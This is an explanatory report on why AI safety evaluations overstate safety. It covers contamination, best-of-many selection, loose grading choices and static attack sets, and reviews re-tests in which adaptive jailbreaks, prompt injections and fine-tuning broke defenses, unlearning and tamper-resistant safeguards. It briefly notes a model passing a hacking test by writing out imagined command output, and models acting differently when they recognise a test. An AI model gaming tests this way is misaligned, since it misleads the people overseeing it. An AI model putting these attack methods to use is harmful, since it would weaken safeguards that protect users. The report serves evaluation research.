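# Preregistration and timestamped holdouts as defenses against overfit AI safety evaluations

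## What makes an AI safety evaluation overfit?

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system causes harm, helps people cause it, or misbehaves when someone tries to make it. Developers, government institutes and independent firms run these tests before a model is released. An evaluation is overfit when the system does well on the attacks and test items the system's developers knew but worse on new ones, which usually makes the system look safer than it is. Similarly, a pupil who has practised on last year's exam does better on it than on this year's.

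Medicine and the social sciences had a related problem earlier, when other teams repeated published studies and found smaller effects or none. Three remedies now have advocates in AI: test sets that developers cannot see, analysis plans that researchers register before they have results, and cryptographic records that show what existed at a given time.

### What a safety evaluation consists of

An evaluator gives the system a set of prompts or tasks, and a grader marks each response. The grader may be a person, a simple rule such as a search for refusal phrases, or a second language model. Someone then calculates a rate from the marks and uses it to support a claim, such as that the model is fit for release. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) examined these stages in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* and found problems at each, from small datasets to unreliable graders.

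Safety evaluation prompts are rarely typical of ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, describes the industry's usual mix as synthetic, handwritten and real user prompts that testers pick because they are difficult, severe or adversarial. A 5% failure rate on such a set does not mean that 5% of everyday conversations go wrong.

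Safety tests that involve attacks usually measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that make a system do what it should refuse or resist. A defense that stops 180 of 200 attacks has an attack success rate of 10%. If the measured rate is too low, the system looks safer than it is. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat the measured rate as an estimate of the chance of success across all the attacks the tester has in mind. The threat model describes those attacks, including the attackers' goals and resources and what counts as success.

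How far a benchmark result generalizes is a separate question. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy across the larger population of similar questions. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a system that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably answer about 60% of further questions from that set. Generalizing to real use is a further step, because the tasks people bring to the system do not come from a standard set.

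Developers estimate a system's performance on new items of the same kind by testing it on a holdout, which is data they keep out of its development. The items they use while building the system are the practice set. The generalization gap is the difference between the system's scores on the practice set and the holdout. If a filter lets through 2% of the practice attacks and 9% of the held-out ones, the gap is 7 points. Developers may store an ordinary holdout on their own servers, where only their discipline keeps them from using it during development. A sealed test set is one that the developer of the tested system cannot see before the test.

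Evaluators can overfit too, by adjusting prompts and settings until a model performs well on the same items they report results on. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, calls this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in drawing out a model's abilities. As a starting point, it recommends using two to five items for exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, with no overlap. The guidance covers automated capability tests but not adversarial testing.

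### Four sources of inflation

The most familiar source of overfitting is training on the test. Developers train models on text from the open web, which includes published tests, so models learn the answers, usually without anyone intending it. This is one form of contamination, which means that test items, answers or close variants reach the model before or during the test. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes a hacking test in which the model had to extract hidden text from a file. Without accessing the file, the model wrote out a command and the output it would have produced, including the hidden text. It then submitted the text and passed. Contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is in a test of dangerous skills like this one, and safer than it is in a test of refusals.

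A developer can also inflate a score by testing many versions and reporting only the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. They counted 27 variants that Meta tested privately before it released Llama 4, under a policy that let some companies choose which score to publish. To test the effect of chance, they submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about ±20 points, so the gap is consistent with chance, but a company that published only the higher score would have gained rank without a better model. Chatbot Arena measures user preference rather than safety, but a developer who tests many defenses and reports only the best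 safety score can inflate it in the same way.

An evaluation can also become overfit when analysts see the results before choosing which grader to trust, which metric to report, or which responses to exclude. Most grading criteria are written in ordinary language, so they are easy to reword. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes the hazard as loosening a criterion after an inconvenient result until the result becomes convenient. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran 60,112 scored tests on six leading models. Replacing the study's language-model grader with a rule that looks for refusal keywords would have created, reversed or overstated four of the five exploratory findings.

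Analysts have this much room partly because no grader is accurate enough to settle the matter. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated graders with 6,642 human labels and found that, on responses to attacks, the graders did only slightly better on average than a coin toss. The sample was harsh because the humans labelled only responses that another automated grader had already flagged as harmful. Still, even a decent grader can produce misleading comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each fail half the time and a grader that grades 80% of each system's responses correctly. The measured attack success rates are 60% and 46%, because the grader makes more false alarms on one system and misses more real failures on the other.

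Analysts have as much freedom in choosing the metric as in choosing the grader. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89%, based on the most promising of 392 responses to each harmful request, and another scored 31%, based on a single response. A request that succeeds 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. Both ways of counting are valid, but an analyst who picks between them after seeing both results can make a model look much safer or much less safe. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, made a similar point by running one experiment in 2,430 versions, varying such things as the model, the system prompt and the handling of outliers. The experiment tested whether an arbitrary number sways a model's estimates as it sways people's. Depending on the version, the results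 showed the same effect as in people, no effect, or the reverse effect.

The last source of overfitting is specific to security. Testers often use a static attack set, a fixed list of attacks written without the tested defense in mind. Suppose a company builds a filter that blocks 98% of the attacks on a well-known list. A real attacker has no reason to stick to that list and can change a blocked attack and try again. The result is an adaptive attack, one designed or adjusted to beat a particular defense. Researchers have broken many published defenses this way. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test of misuse works only if the evaluators are better than the real attackers at finding ways in. They cite a test of whether GPT-4 Turbo could exploit a common type of software flaw. The first evaluators measured a success rate of 5%. A second team gave the same model better tools and measured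 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

Contamination, picking the best variant and late analysis choices all distort the estimate of how a system would do on new items of the same kind, and a clean measurement on such items exposes the distortion. That check can miss the problem with the fourth source, static attacks. A static attack set can give an accurate estimate for attacks of its own kind and still badly understate the risk, because attackers have moved on to another kind. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can also make a model look safer than it is, but it is not overfitting in the sense used here because it can distort results even on completely new items.

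### The best of twenty defenses

How large an error can honest selection produce? Suppose a company builds twenty variants of a defense, and every one has a true attack success rate of 10%. It tests each variant on a separate random sample of 200 attack prompts of the same kind. On average 20 attacks get through, but chance moves the count up and down. The standard error, the typical size of that movement, is

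√(0.10 × 0.90 / 200) ≈ 0.0212, or about 2.1 percentage points.

Most of the variants will therefore score somewhere between 8% and 12%, and a few will land further out. The company keeps the one with the lowest rate. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, set out the statistics of this step. With normally distributed errors, the best of four equally good candidates beats the average by 1.03 standard errors, and the best of sixteen by 1.77. For twenty the figure is about 1.87, which gives

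10 − 1.87 × 2.12 ≈ 6.

So the winner will show an attack success rate of about 6%, or 12 successful attacks when its true rate of 10% predicts 20. The company could truthfully report that figure with the simplest textbook 95% confidence interval, which runs from 2.7% to 9.3%. That interval excludes the true rate because the formula doesn't adjust for choosing the best of twenty variants. On 200 new prompts, the same defense will average about 10%, because the company selected it for a result that was low by chance.

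This calculation assumes that the twenty errors are independent. If the company runs all the variants on the same 200 prompts, they share some of the error. An easy batch of prompts makes every variant look better, so it doesn't help any one of them win. If half of the error variance were shared, the winner would show about 7.2% on average instead of 6%. Half is plausible. Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions and kept the best of four rewrites in each round, and between 44% and 60% of the error variance in a rewrite's measured gain was specific to that rewrite.

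Real variants also differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead is genuine. If the true rates vary as much as the noise does, about half of the lead should remain on new prompts. Hu and Tang, using only 16 test items, found that between 1% and 51% of the lead remained.

More test items help a lot. With 2,000 prompts per variant instead of 200, the best of the twenty would show about 8.7%. In a preregistered study, Hu and Tang compared the final score on the items used for selection with accuracy on 600 held-out items. The selection score was 13 to 20 points higher than the held-out accuracy with 16 selection items, and 1 to 5 points higher with 256. Their process reused the same items every round, so these figures also include adaptive overfitting, the inflation that builds up when someone keeps changing a system in response to its earlier scores on one test.

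### Three practices and their targets

A sealed test set is meant to prevent contamination and selection of the best variant, because developers who cannot see the items cannot train on them or use them to choose a winner. Running the winning defense once on 200 sealed prompts would, on average, bring the company's 6% back to 10%. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes a new program in which developers volunteer their models for testing on data the developers have not seen.

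Preregistration is meant to keep researchers from choosing the grader, metric and exclusions after they see the results. They make a dated, unalterable record of their hypotheses, methods and analysis beforehand. Analyses in the record count as confirmatory, while any added later count as exploratory and need follow-up before they can be treated as findings. Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses about forecasting a model's misbehavior and reported that one had failed, because their forecasts did not beat the assumption that nothing would change. Gringras calls the practice "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation.

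A trusted timestamp is evidence from an outside party or public ledger that a file existed by a given time. Researchers pair it with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file and from which nobody can feasibly recover the contents. For instance, *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) gives its study plan's hash and registration time, 07:23 UTC on 3 November 2026. A timestamp removes no inflation by itself, but it lets outsiders check that a plan came before the results, or that a secret test has not changed since a given date. It therefore supports preregistration and holdouts against the same three sources of inflation. Dates can also create a kind of holdout. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered its protocol on 25 March 2026 and then ran it on six models that companies released later, which nobody could have tried out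 beforehand.

Preregistration and timestamped holdouts are not designed to solve the problem of fixed attacks. A company can seal its list of attacks, register its analysis and timestamp both, but the list will still contain no attacks written against the finished defense.

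## How have reported defenses fared against new attacks?

Most published defenses that researchers have re-tested did much worse against new attacks than their designers had reported. The longest record is for image classifiers, programs that label what a picture shows. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, and they measure a defense by the classifier's accuracy on such pictures. Higher accuracy means a stronger defense, as does a lower attack success rate.

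### Image classifiers

In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded ten out of ten proposed methods for detecting adversarial examples, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested nine defenses from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They had little room to pick easy targets because they took every accepted defense that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the classifier, except two that came with mathematical proofs.

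All nine papers had claimed high robustness. Athalye and his co-authors broke six of the defenses completely and one partly. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven, to 5% and 9% for two more, and to 55% for the partly broken one. Three of these figures somewhat understate the proposed defenses, because the designers had proposed combining them with adversarial training, which means training the classifier on adversarial examples, and the figures are for the defenses alone. The two unbroken defenses both relied on adversarial training and kept modest accuracies of 47% and 15%, under different limits on how much the attacker could change a picture. The new attacks did not contradict the designers' claims for the defense that kept 47%.

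### Why a failed search can look like a strong defense

Most attacks on classifiers are searches. The attack program uses the gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's output, to find changes that would push the classifier toward a mistake. It makes those changes and repeats the process hundreds or thousands of times.

Some defenses make a model's loss surface flat, jagged or randomly shifting, so an attack that follows gradients gets stuck even though adversarial examples still exist. Athalye and colleagues call this effect obfuscated gradients, and they found it in all seven of the defenses they broke. A tester who sees only that the attack failed cannot tell whether there were no adversarial examples or the attack was unable to find them. An attacker who searches in another way can still find them.

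The designers needed a better attack, because chance did not cause these failures. If they had repeated their tests on thousands of new pictures, the same search would have got stuck in the same way and produced the same reassuring score.

To help designers notice the problem, Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs. Each is a result that should not occur when the search works properly:

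- an attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many;
- an attacker who cannot see inside the classifier does better than one who can;
- some pictures survive even when the attacker may change them without limit;
- random guessing finds adversarial examples that the search misses;
- allowing larger changes does not help the attacker.

The list of five signs of gradient obfuscation came with a caution that it might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat a defense with none of the signs as sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, cite eight papers that used the list this way. Their counterexample is a published defense that adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the signs. Against a standard attack, the noise raised one network's accuracy from 65.4% to 70.3%. Against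 an attack that allowed for the noise, the defended network's accuracy was 62.7%, lower than without the noise. The same reversal appeared in all 16 versions they tested.

The checklist failed here because it had a gap. A public checklist also allows adaptive overfitting, because designers can keep revising a defense until it shows none of the signs.

### Defenses that had already faced adaptive attacks

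Designers responded to these failures by testing their defenses with adaptive attacks. Almost none did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked whether the better testing had produced better defenses. They chose 13 defenses from three leading conferences, only one per underlying idea, and reported on every defense they had initially selected.

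New attacks lowered the accuracy of all 13 defenses tested, in most cases to that of an undefended classifier. The researchers contacted the designers of each defense before publishing. Twelve of the 13 teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the defenses' designers had tried. Many designers had reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense, without changing it to fit their own. A designer also has little reason to keep improving an attack that has just failed. An attack can therefore be called "adaptive" because someone aimed it at a particular defense, even if they made little effort to get it to work.

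Some re-tests find much smaller errors. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, examined 17 classifiers whose defenses all used adversarial training. For six of them, a new attack lowered measured accuracy by a little over 2 percentage points compared with the best previous single attack. The five warning signs would not have revealed this small overestimate. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, adversarial training still works in practice, although it scales poorly to large models, somewhat reduces accuracy on ordinary images and does not carry over to other kinds of attack.

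### Language models

Language models face two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to do something it should refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model reads for the user, such as a web page or an email.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 defenses, chosen to cover a wide range of techniques, against new attacks. The designers of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The success rate against one defense rose from 2% to 96%, and automated attacks succeeded 71% of the time even against the defense that resisted them best.

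Chance and selection cannot explain a gap between near-zero and 90% attack success. Even the best of a million defense variants with a true attack success rate of 90% would show a rate of about 80% on 200 prompts. For such a defense to show a rate near zero, the test must contain attacks that are much easier to stop than the ones a determined attacker would use.

Nasr and colleagues tested two defenses that work by changing the prompt. They first used the fixed attacks from a public benchmark, which succeeded as little as 1% of the time. Their adaptive attacks then succeeded more than 95% of the time. A sealed set of similar fixed attacks would probably have succeeded as rarely as the public ones.

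Other defenses may have had a second problem, because their designers had trained or tuned them on known attacks. The re-test does not separate the two causes. Separating them would require running new attacks of the old kind alongside the adaptive ones and measuring the rise under each.

Part of the rise also comes from repeated attempts, since a fixed attack gets only one try at each task. Nasr and colleagues allowed a large amount of computing power because they wanted to know whether the defenses could be broken, not how much effort it would take. Their figures are therefore little help in judging how much a defense slows an attacker down, and the researchers accept that filters can still stop unsophisticated attempts. But automated attacks do not show the worst case. In a comparison on selected tasks, the more than 500 people who entered a competition to break the defenses collectively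 succeeded on every task, while the automated search succeeded on 69%.

The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks was smaller in a study of prompt injection by He, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. They ran both types against seven defenses and recorded the most successful attack of each type. On one small model, the average attack success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On a second model it rose 11.5 percentage points, for an average rise of 15.8 points across the two.

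The design of the comparison could have inflated this gap. Because adaptive attacks take a lot of resources, He and colleagues ran them on only 40 cases selected as vulnerable, where any attack should do better, but ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases. For a single defense, a rate of about 42% on 40 cases also has a standard error of nearly 8 percentage points, and taking the most successful of six attacks pushes the rate up further.

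The measured gap may also be too small. In this study, attacks got past two of the defenses no more than 50% of the time, but Nasr and colleagues got past the same two at least 95% of the time. The figures are not directly comparable because the teams used different models, but they suggest that the measured gap depends heavily on the attacker's skill and effort.

He and colleagues also built a new defense that kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%. The result is promising, but it comes from the defense's own designers, and Tramèr and colleagues overturned such results 13 times.

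### Safeguards against tampering

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then remove the model's refusals by training it further. Tamper-resistant safeguards are meant to survive this extra training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced one called TAR and described it as the first to withstand its designers' demanding tests.

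Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-tested TAR and a similar safeguard called RepNoise. They chose these two because the designers had stated clearly which attackers they were defending against and what would count as failure. The version of TAR they studied aims to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons, which the designers measured with multiple-choice questions. The protected model scored about 25%, the score expected from random guessing. The designers had reported that two attacks recovered none of the knowledge and that a third raised the score to about 45%.

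Qi and colleagues ran the same three attacks five times each with the designers' code. They changed only the random seed, a number that controls chance details such as the order of the training examples. For every attack, the highest score from the five runs was above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR. The designers' figures fell within the range of the reruns, so their results were genuine but happened to favor the defense.

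Chance was a cause here. If an attack works with 40% of seeds, a tester who runs it once has a 60% chance of seeing it fail, but the chance of five failures in five runs is only about 8%.

It is fair to judge a defense by the best of five attacks, because an attacker can keep the model from the most successful run, which has the knowledge, and discard the other four. Picking the best of twenty defenses is misleading because a score that was high by luck disappears on new prompts. The test has more than 1,200 questions, so its standard error is only about 1.4 points, too small to explain the best attack's high score.

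The RepNoise paper reported that its model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after tampering. The paper's code switched off random shuffling of the training examples, so repeating the test would have given the same result every time. When Qi and colleagues switched shuffling on, the worst of five runs produced a model about as harmful as an unprotected one at two of the three learning rates.

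Other small changes to the tests also affected the results. Both safeguards did worse when Qi and colleagues used a standard training program instead of the designers' own. An early version of TAR scored above 45% without any tampering when they changed the question format and how they read the answers. A later version fixed this but was overcautious on harmless biology questions.

A paper's emphasis can also mislead. The TAR paper reported good average results across 28 attacks. It included an attack that largely broke the safeguard, but its security claims did not stress that result. Because an attacker needs only one method that works, an average is better suited to questions about typical conditions than to claims about security.

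Designers also choose how long an attack lasts. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed fifteen defenses against harmful training and tested six on four models. They ran one standard attack at three training speeds, for longer than a short test would. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one model at the highest speed, the six defended versions finished between 0.515 and 0.527, while the undefended version finished at 0.528.

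Any rise counted toward the 72, and the smallest was only 0.022. One defense kept one of the models below 0.07 throughout, but that version was much less capable than the undefended model from the start. In some other runs, the model became more harmful but lost much of its general ability, which would make it less useful to an attacker. Zloczower and colleagues used one seed per run, so luck could have affected individual results, but it is unlikely to explain a rise in all 72 runs.

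In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first of three passes through the training data, over about the same stretch as in the undefended model. Many of the defenses therefore caused little delay, and the length of training does not fully explain the rise. The re-testers built the defended models themselves and adapted one defense designed for another purpose, so some designers could fairly object that a better version would have lasted longer.

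### Unlearning

Unlearning methods are meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model so that no attack can recover it. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-tested RMU, which they considered the strongest such method, in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. The original model correctly answered 64.4% of a set of questions on hazardous biology. After unlearning, it scored 29.9%, not far above guessing. Their most effective attack raised its score to 64.7%.

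Łucki and colleagues recovered the missing information without teaching it to the model again. RMU had therefore hidden the knowledge rather than removed it, a difference that could not be seen from the low test score. Qi and colleagues found the same with TAR and RepNoise. A second unlearning method, NPO, resisted better, with its score rising from 29.5% to at most 47.4% in the main comparison, although more extensive training restored the rest of the lost performance.

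How far RMU failed depends partly on what its designers had claimed. They assumed an attacker who could only send prompts, whereas Łucki and colleagues had full access to the model. The designers had also reported that further training could undo RMU. Their test was a fair measure of RMU against attackers who can only send prompts, but it could not support the broader claim that the knowledge was gone.

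Developers have begun to use such safeguards in models they release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites OpenAI, which trained versions of its open-weight gpt-oss models to be harmful and reported that these versions stayed below its thresholds for high capability. The report still describes the effectiveness of safeguards against real attacks as uncertain, because robustness remains hard to evaluate.

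### Which defenses get re-tested

None of these studies gives a failure rate for defenses in general, because the re-testers chose which defenses to test. The nine ICLR defenses come closest to a complete group, but even if they were a random sample of similar defenses, seven failures out of nine would fit a true failure rate anywhere from 40% to 97%. The other teams looked for variety, clear claims or a leading method, and covered only a small part of the field. *TamperBench* (2026) reports that dozens of defenses have been proposed against tampering alone.

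The choice of which defenses to re-test could bias the record in either direction. Researchers will probably start with defenses they suspect are weak, and failed attacks make less interesting papers. However, defenses from leading conferences have already passed expert review, so the ones nobody re-tests may well be worse. Commercial defenses are harder to study because companies keep the details private, but Nasr and colleagues got past one such filter, Google's Model Armor, more than 90% of the time.

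One working attack is enough to show that a defense is weak, but a defense may survive only because its testers gave up too early. Adversarial training for image classifiers deserves more confidence than a new defense with a better score, because several teams have attacked it since 2018 and it has kept much of its measured strength.

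## How much do leaked and overused tests inflate scores?

Stronger attacks caused most of the failures in re-tested defenses, so those failures can't be used to measure how much a score rises when test items leak or when developers use one test for years. To measure that, researchers build a second test as similar as possible to the first and compare the scores. They have mostly done this for tests of abilities such as recognizing pictures, solving arithmetic problems and fixing software.

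Contamination from leaked tests and adaptive overfitting from overused tests need separate measurements, because overuse can inflate scores even if no model ever trains on a test item.

### Rebuilding ImageNet

ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10 are collections of labelled photographs for training and comparing image classifiers. By 2019, researchers had spent almost ten years tuning classifiers on their test pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for both in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019).

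Recht and colleagues followed the original procedure for building ImageNet as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded in about the same years. Paid online workers viewed the photographs in grids of 48 and picked out the ones that showed a given object, such as a goldfish. At least ten workers judged each photograph, and the share who picked it became its selection frequency. The researchers then chose ten photographs for each of 1,000 kinds of object, matching the mix of selection frequencies in the original test.

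Every classifier was less accurate on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet classifier dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%.

Recht and colleagues divide such a drop into three parts:

drop in accuracy = adaptive overfitting + difference in difficulty + chance

Chance explains little of the drop, because a test of 10,000 pictures has a margin of error of at most 1 point. Testing one classifier can't separate the other two parts of the drop, so the researchers compared classifiers from different years. The later ones had been through more rounds of tuning on the same test pictures. If overuse had caused the drop, their gains over earlier classifiers should have been smaller on the new test than on the old one.

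Classifiers that scored higher on the old tests generally lost less accuracy on the new ones. Each extra point of accuracy on the old ImageNet test went with 1.1 extra points on the new one, and for CIFAR-10 the figure was 1.7. AlexNet, an early neural network, lost 12.5 points on ImageNet, while the best classifier lost 10.7. The rankings also changed little. None of the eight ImageNet classifiers that the paper lists in detail moved more than three places in a ranking of more than 60.

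These results rule out the worst case, in which years of apparent progress were only progress on one set of pictures, but not a milder one in which overuse raised every classifier's score by the same amount. That would have left the rankings and the gains unchanged.

### Why a new test may be harder

Recht and colleagues suspected that their new pictures were slightly harder, so they built two more test sets from the same pool of photographs. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test when they chose the pictures that workers had picked most often, and 3.2 points lower when they took any picture that at least 70% of workers had picked. On the matched set, it was 11.8 points lower. All three sets contained correctly labelled pictures from the same source, but the selection method changed average accuracy by about 14 points.

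That still left a puzzle, because the matched set was supposed to be as easy as the original. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found the reason. With only ten or so workers per picture, a selection frequency is a rough estimate. ImageNet's makers had already thrown out most of the confusing photographs, but the new pool from Flickr still contained many. A count of nine workers out of ten was therefore more likely to be due to luck for a Flickr picture than for an ImageNet one. Similarly, the top-scoring of twenty equally good defenses looks better than it is because its score is partly luck.

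Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture to 40 workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones, so the two sets were not well matched. Correcting for this left only about 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of an 11.7-point drop unexplained, and overuse could account for all, some or none of that remainder.

The same mistake is easy to make with safety tests. Suppose a team writes 500 new harmful prompts and discards as too easy the ones that current models refuse. The remaining prompts will be harder than the old ones, so every model will score worse on them and look overfit, even if its developers never saw the old test.

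### Overuse in 120 competitions

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, usually splits each test set at random into a public and a private part, so the two are equally hard on average. Competitors see their public score after every submission and can try again as often as the rules allow. Their private scores, which determine the winner, stay hidden until the end. Public scores that are consistently higher than private ones therefore point to overuse of the public part rather than a difference in difficulty.

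*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each, focusing on the 34 scored by simple accuracy. In all but five of those 34, the average difference between public and private scores was about 2 points or less, and the private average was higher about as often as the public one.

The five exceptions had other problems. One had a non-random split, and another drew its whole test set from brain recordings of only seven people. The other three had a public or private part with 90 to 209 items.

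Overuse had some effect, but it was small. A more sensitive statistical check found larger differences than chance would produce in most of the four biggest competitions, especially among the top tenth of submissions. In the one big competition where the top submissions' public scores were clearly too high, the excess was about 1 point.

Several things could explain why years of reuse inflated scores so little. Many classifiers resemble one another and make the same mistakes, so the choice between them depends less on luck. People who adopt only clear improvements also learn little about a test's quirks, an idea formalized in the theory of test reuse. The tests were also large. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum, and the competition with the most submissions, more than 35,000, had nearly 500,000 test items.

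Safety tests are usually far smaller. JailbreakBench, a public set of prompts for testing refusals, has 100 harmful ones. If twenty defenses each had a true attack success rate of 10% and independent errors, the lowest measured rate would average about 4.8% on 100 prompts, but about 9.4% on 10,000. A typical safety test therefore most resembles the small Kaggle competitions that Roelofs and colleagues set aside as exceptions.

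Kaggle competitors also had a reason to avoid overfitting, because only the private score determined who won. A company that publishes its score on a public safety test doesn't have that incentive. Both studies are good evidence that careful people can reuse a large test many times, but weaker evidence about a small test where people are rewarded for the public score.

### A twin for a mathematics test

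Leakage is a greater risk for language models, which learn from the open web, than for image classifiers trained on a fixed set of pictures. GSM8k, a public set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, was an obvious candidate for leakage. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned a matching set, GSM1k, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People wrote its 1,205 problems without help from any language model.

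Zhang and colleagues tried to make the twin as difficult as GSM8k. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems and wrote a new one with the same number of steps. Other people then solved the new problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded any problem on which the answers disagreed. It then removed problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8k.

Three checks suggest that the match was good:

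- When people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new test may be slightly easier.
- Two models that predate GSM8k, and so could not have trained on it, scored about the same on both.

The last check is especially useful because a difference in difficulty would have affected the old models too, although a small difference might not show up in their low scores.

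The gaps varied widely between models, and the largest drop on the new problems was about 8 points. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did better on the old test, while the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, showed little or no gap. For a model that scores 70% on tests of this size, the gap has a standard error of nearly 2 points from chance alone. A gap of 2 or 3 points in one model is therefore weak evidence of inflation, but gaps in the same direction across a whole family are hard to explain by chance.

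Even the overfit models had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2, a small model, scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether leakage was the cause. A model usually assigns higher probability to text it has trained on, so they measured the probability each model assigned to the GSM8k questions. Models with larger gaps tended to assign higher probabilities, but the correlation was modest, at 0.36. One of the most overfit models did not assign the questions especially high probability. The Llemma models did, and their developers had found a few GSM8k problems in the training data, but these models showed almost no gap.

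Leakage is neither necessary nor sufficient for a gap. Developers can also produce one by training on problems very similar to the test's, or by choosing the version of a model that scores best on the test. And a strong model may have seen the answers but show no gap because it can solve new problems just as well. This may explain why Mistral Large was the only model in its family without a gap, since its developers seem unlikely to have filtered the training data for that model alone.

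### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Leaked details matter more when skill cannot replace them, as the programming test SWE-bench Verified shows. Each of its 500 tasks is based on a real bug that programmers have already fixed in an open-source project. A model reads the bug's description and changes the code, and hidden tests check the change. OpenAI released the test in 2024, after experts had removed tasks with unfair tests or unclear descriptions from an earlier version.

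OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved reliably in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the hidden tests required details that a correct solution did not need, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the task description.

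The audit covered only tasks that a strong model often failed, so the share of faulty tasks in the whole set may be much lower than 59.4%. Still, the 82 faulty tasks it found make up about 16% of the full 500. A model that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score about 84%, not far above the best score at the time, 80.9%.

OpenAI also looked for leakage in its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Another model questioned each one about every task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the task. The questioning model had the answers and might have given them away, so a separate model checked the strongest cases for hints.

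Faulty tests lower scores by rejecting good work, but leakage can offset this because a model that has memorized the original fix may reproduce the unstated detail needed to pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model recalled a setting that the description did not require and that appeared in a later version of the software.

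OpenAI does not estimate how many points leakage added. If all 31 of those GPT-5.2 solutions came from memory, they would account for about 6 points. The true figure could be lower, because the model may have guessed some of the details, or higher, because memory may also have helped with ordinary tasks.

### Publishing the best of many scores

Singh and colleagues counted 27 private Meta variants on Chatbot Arena and another 16 on the same operators' ranking for models that handle images. They also submitted two versions of one model, both of which had done well in internal tests, to see how much a developer could gain by publishing only the better score. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, and nine other models ranked between them.

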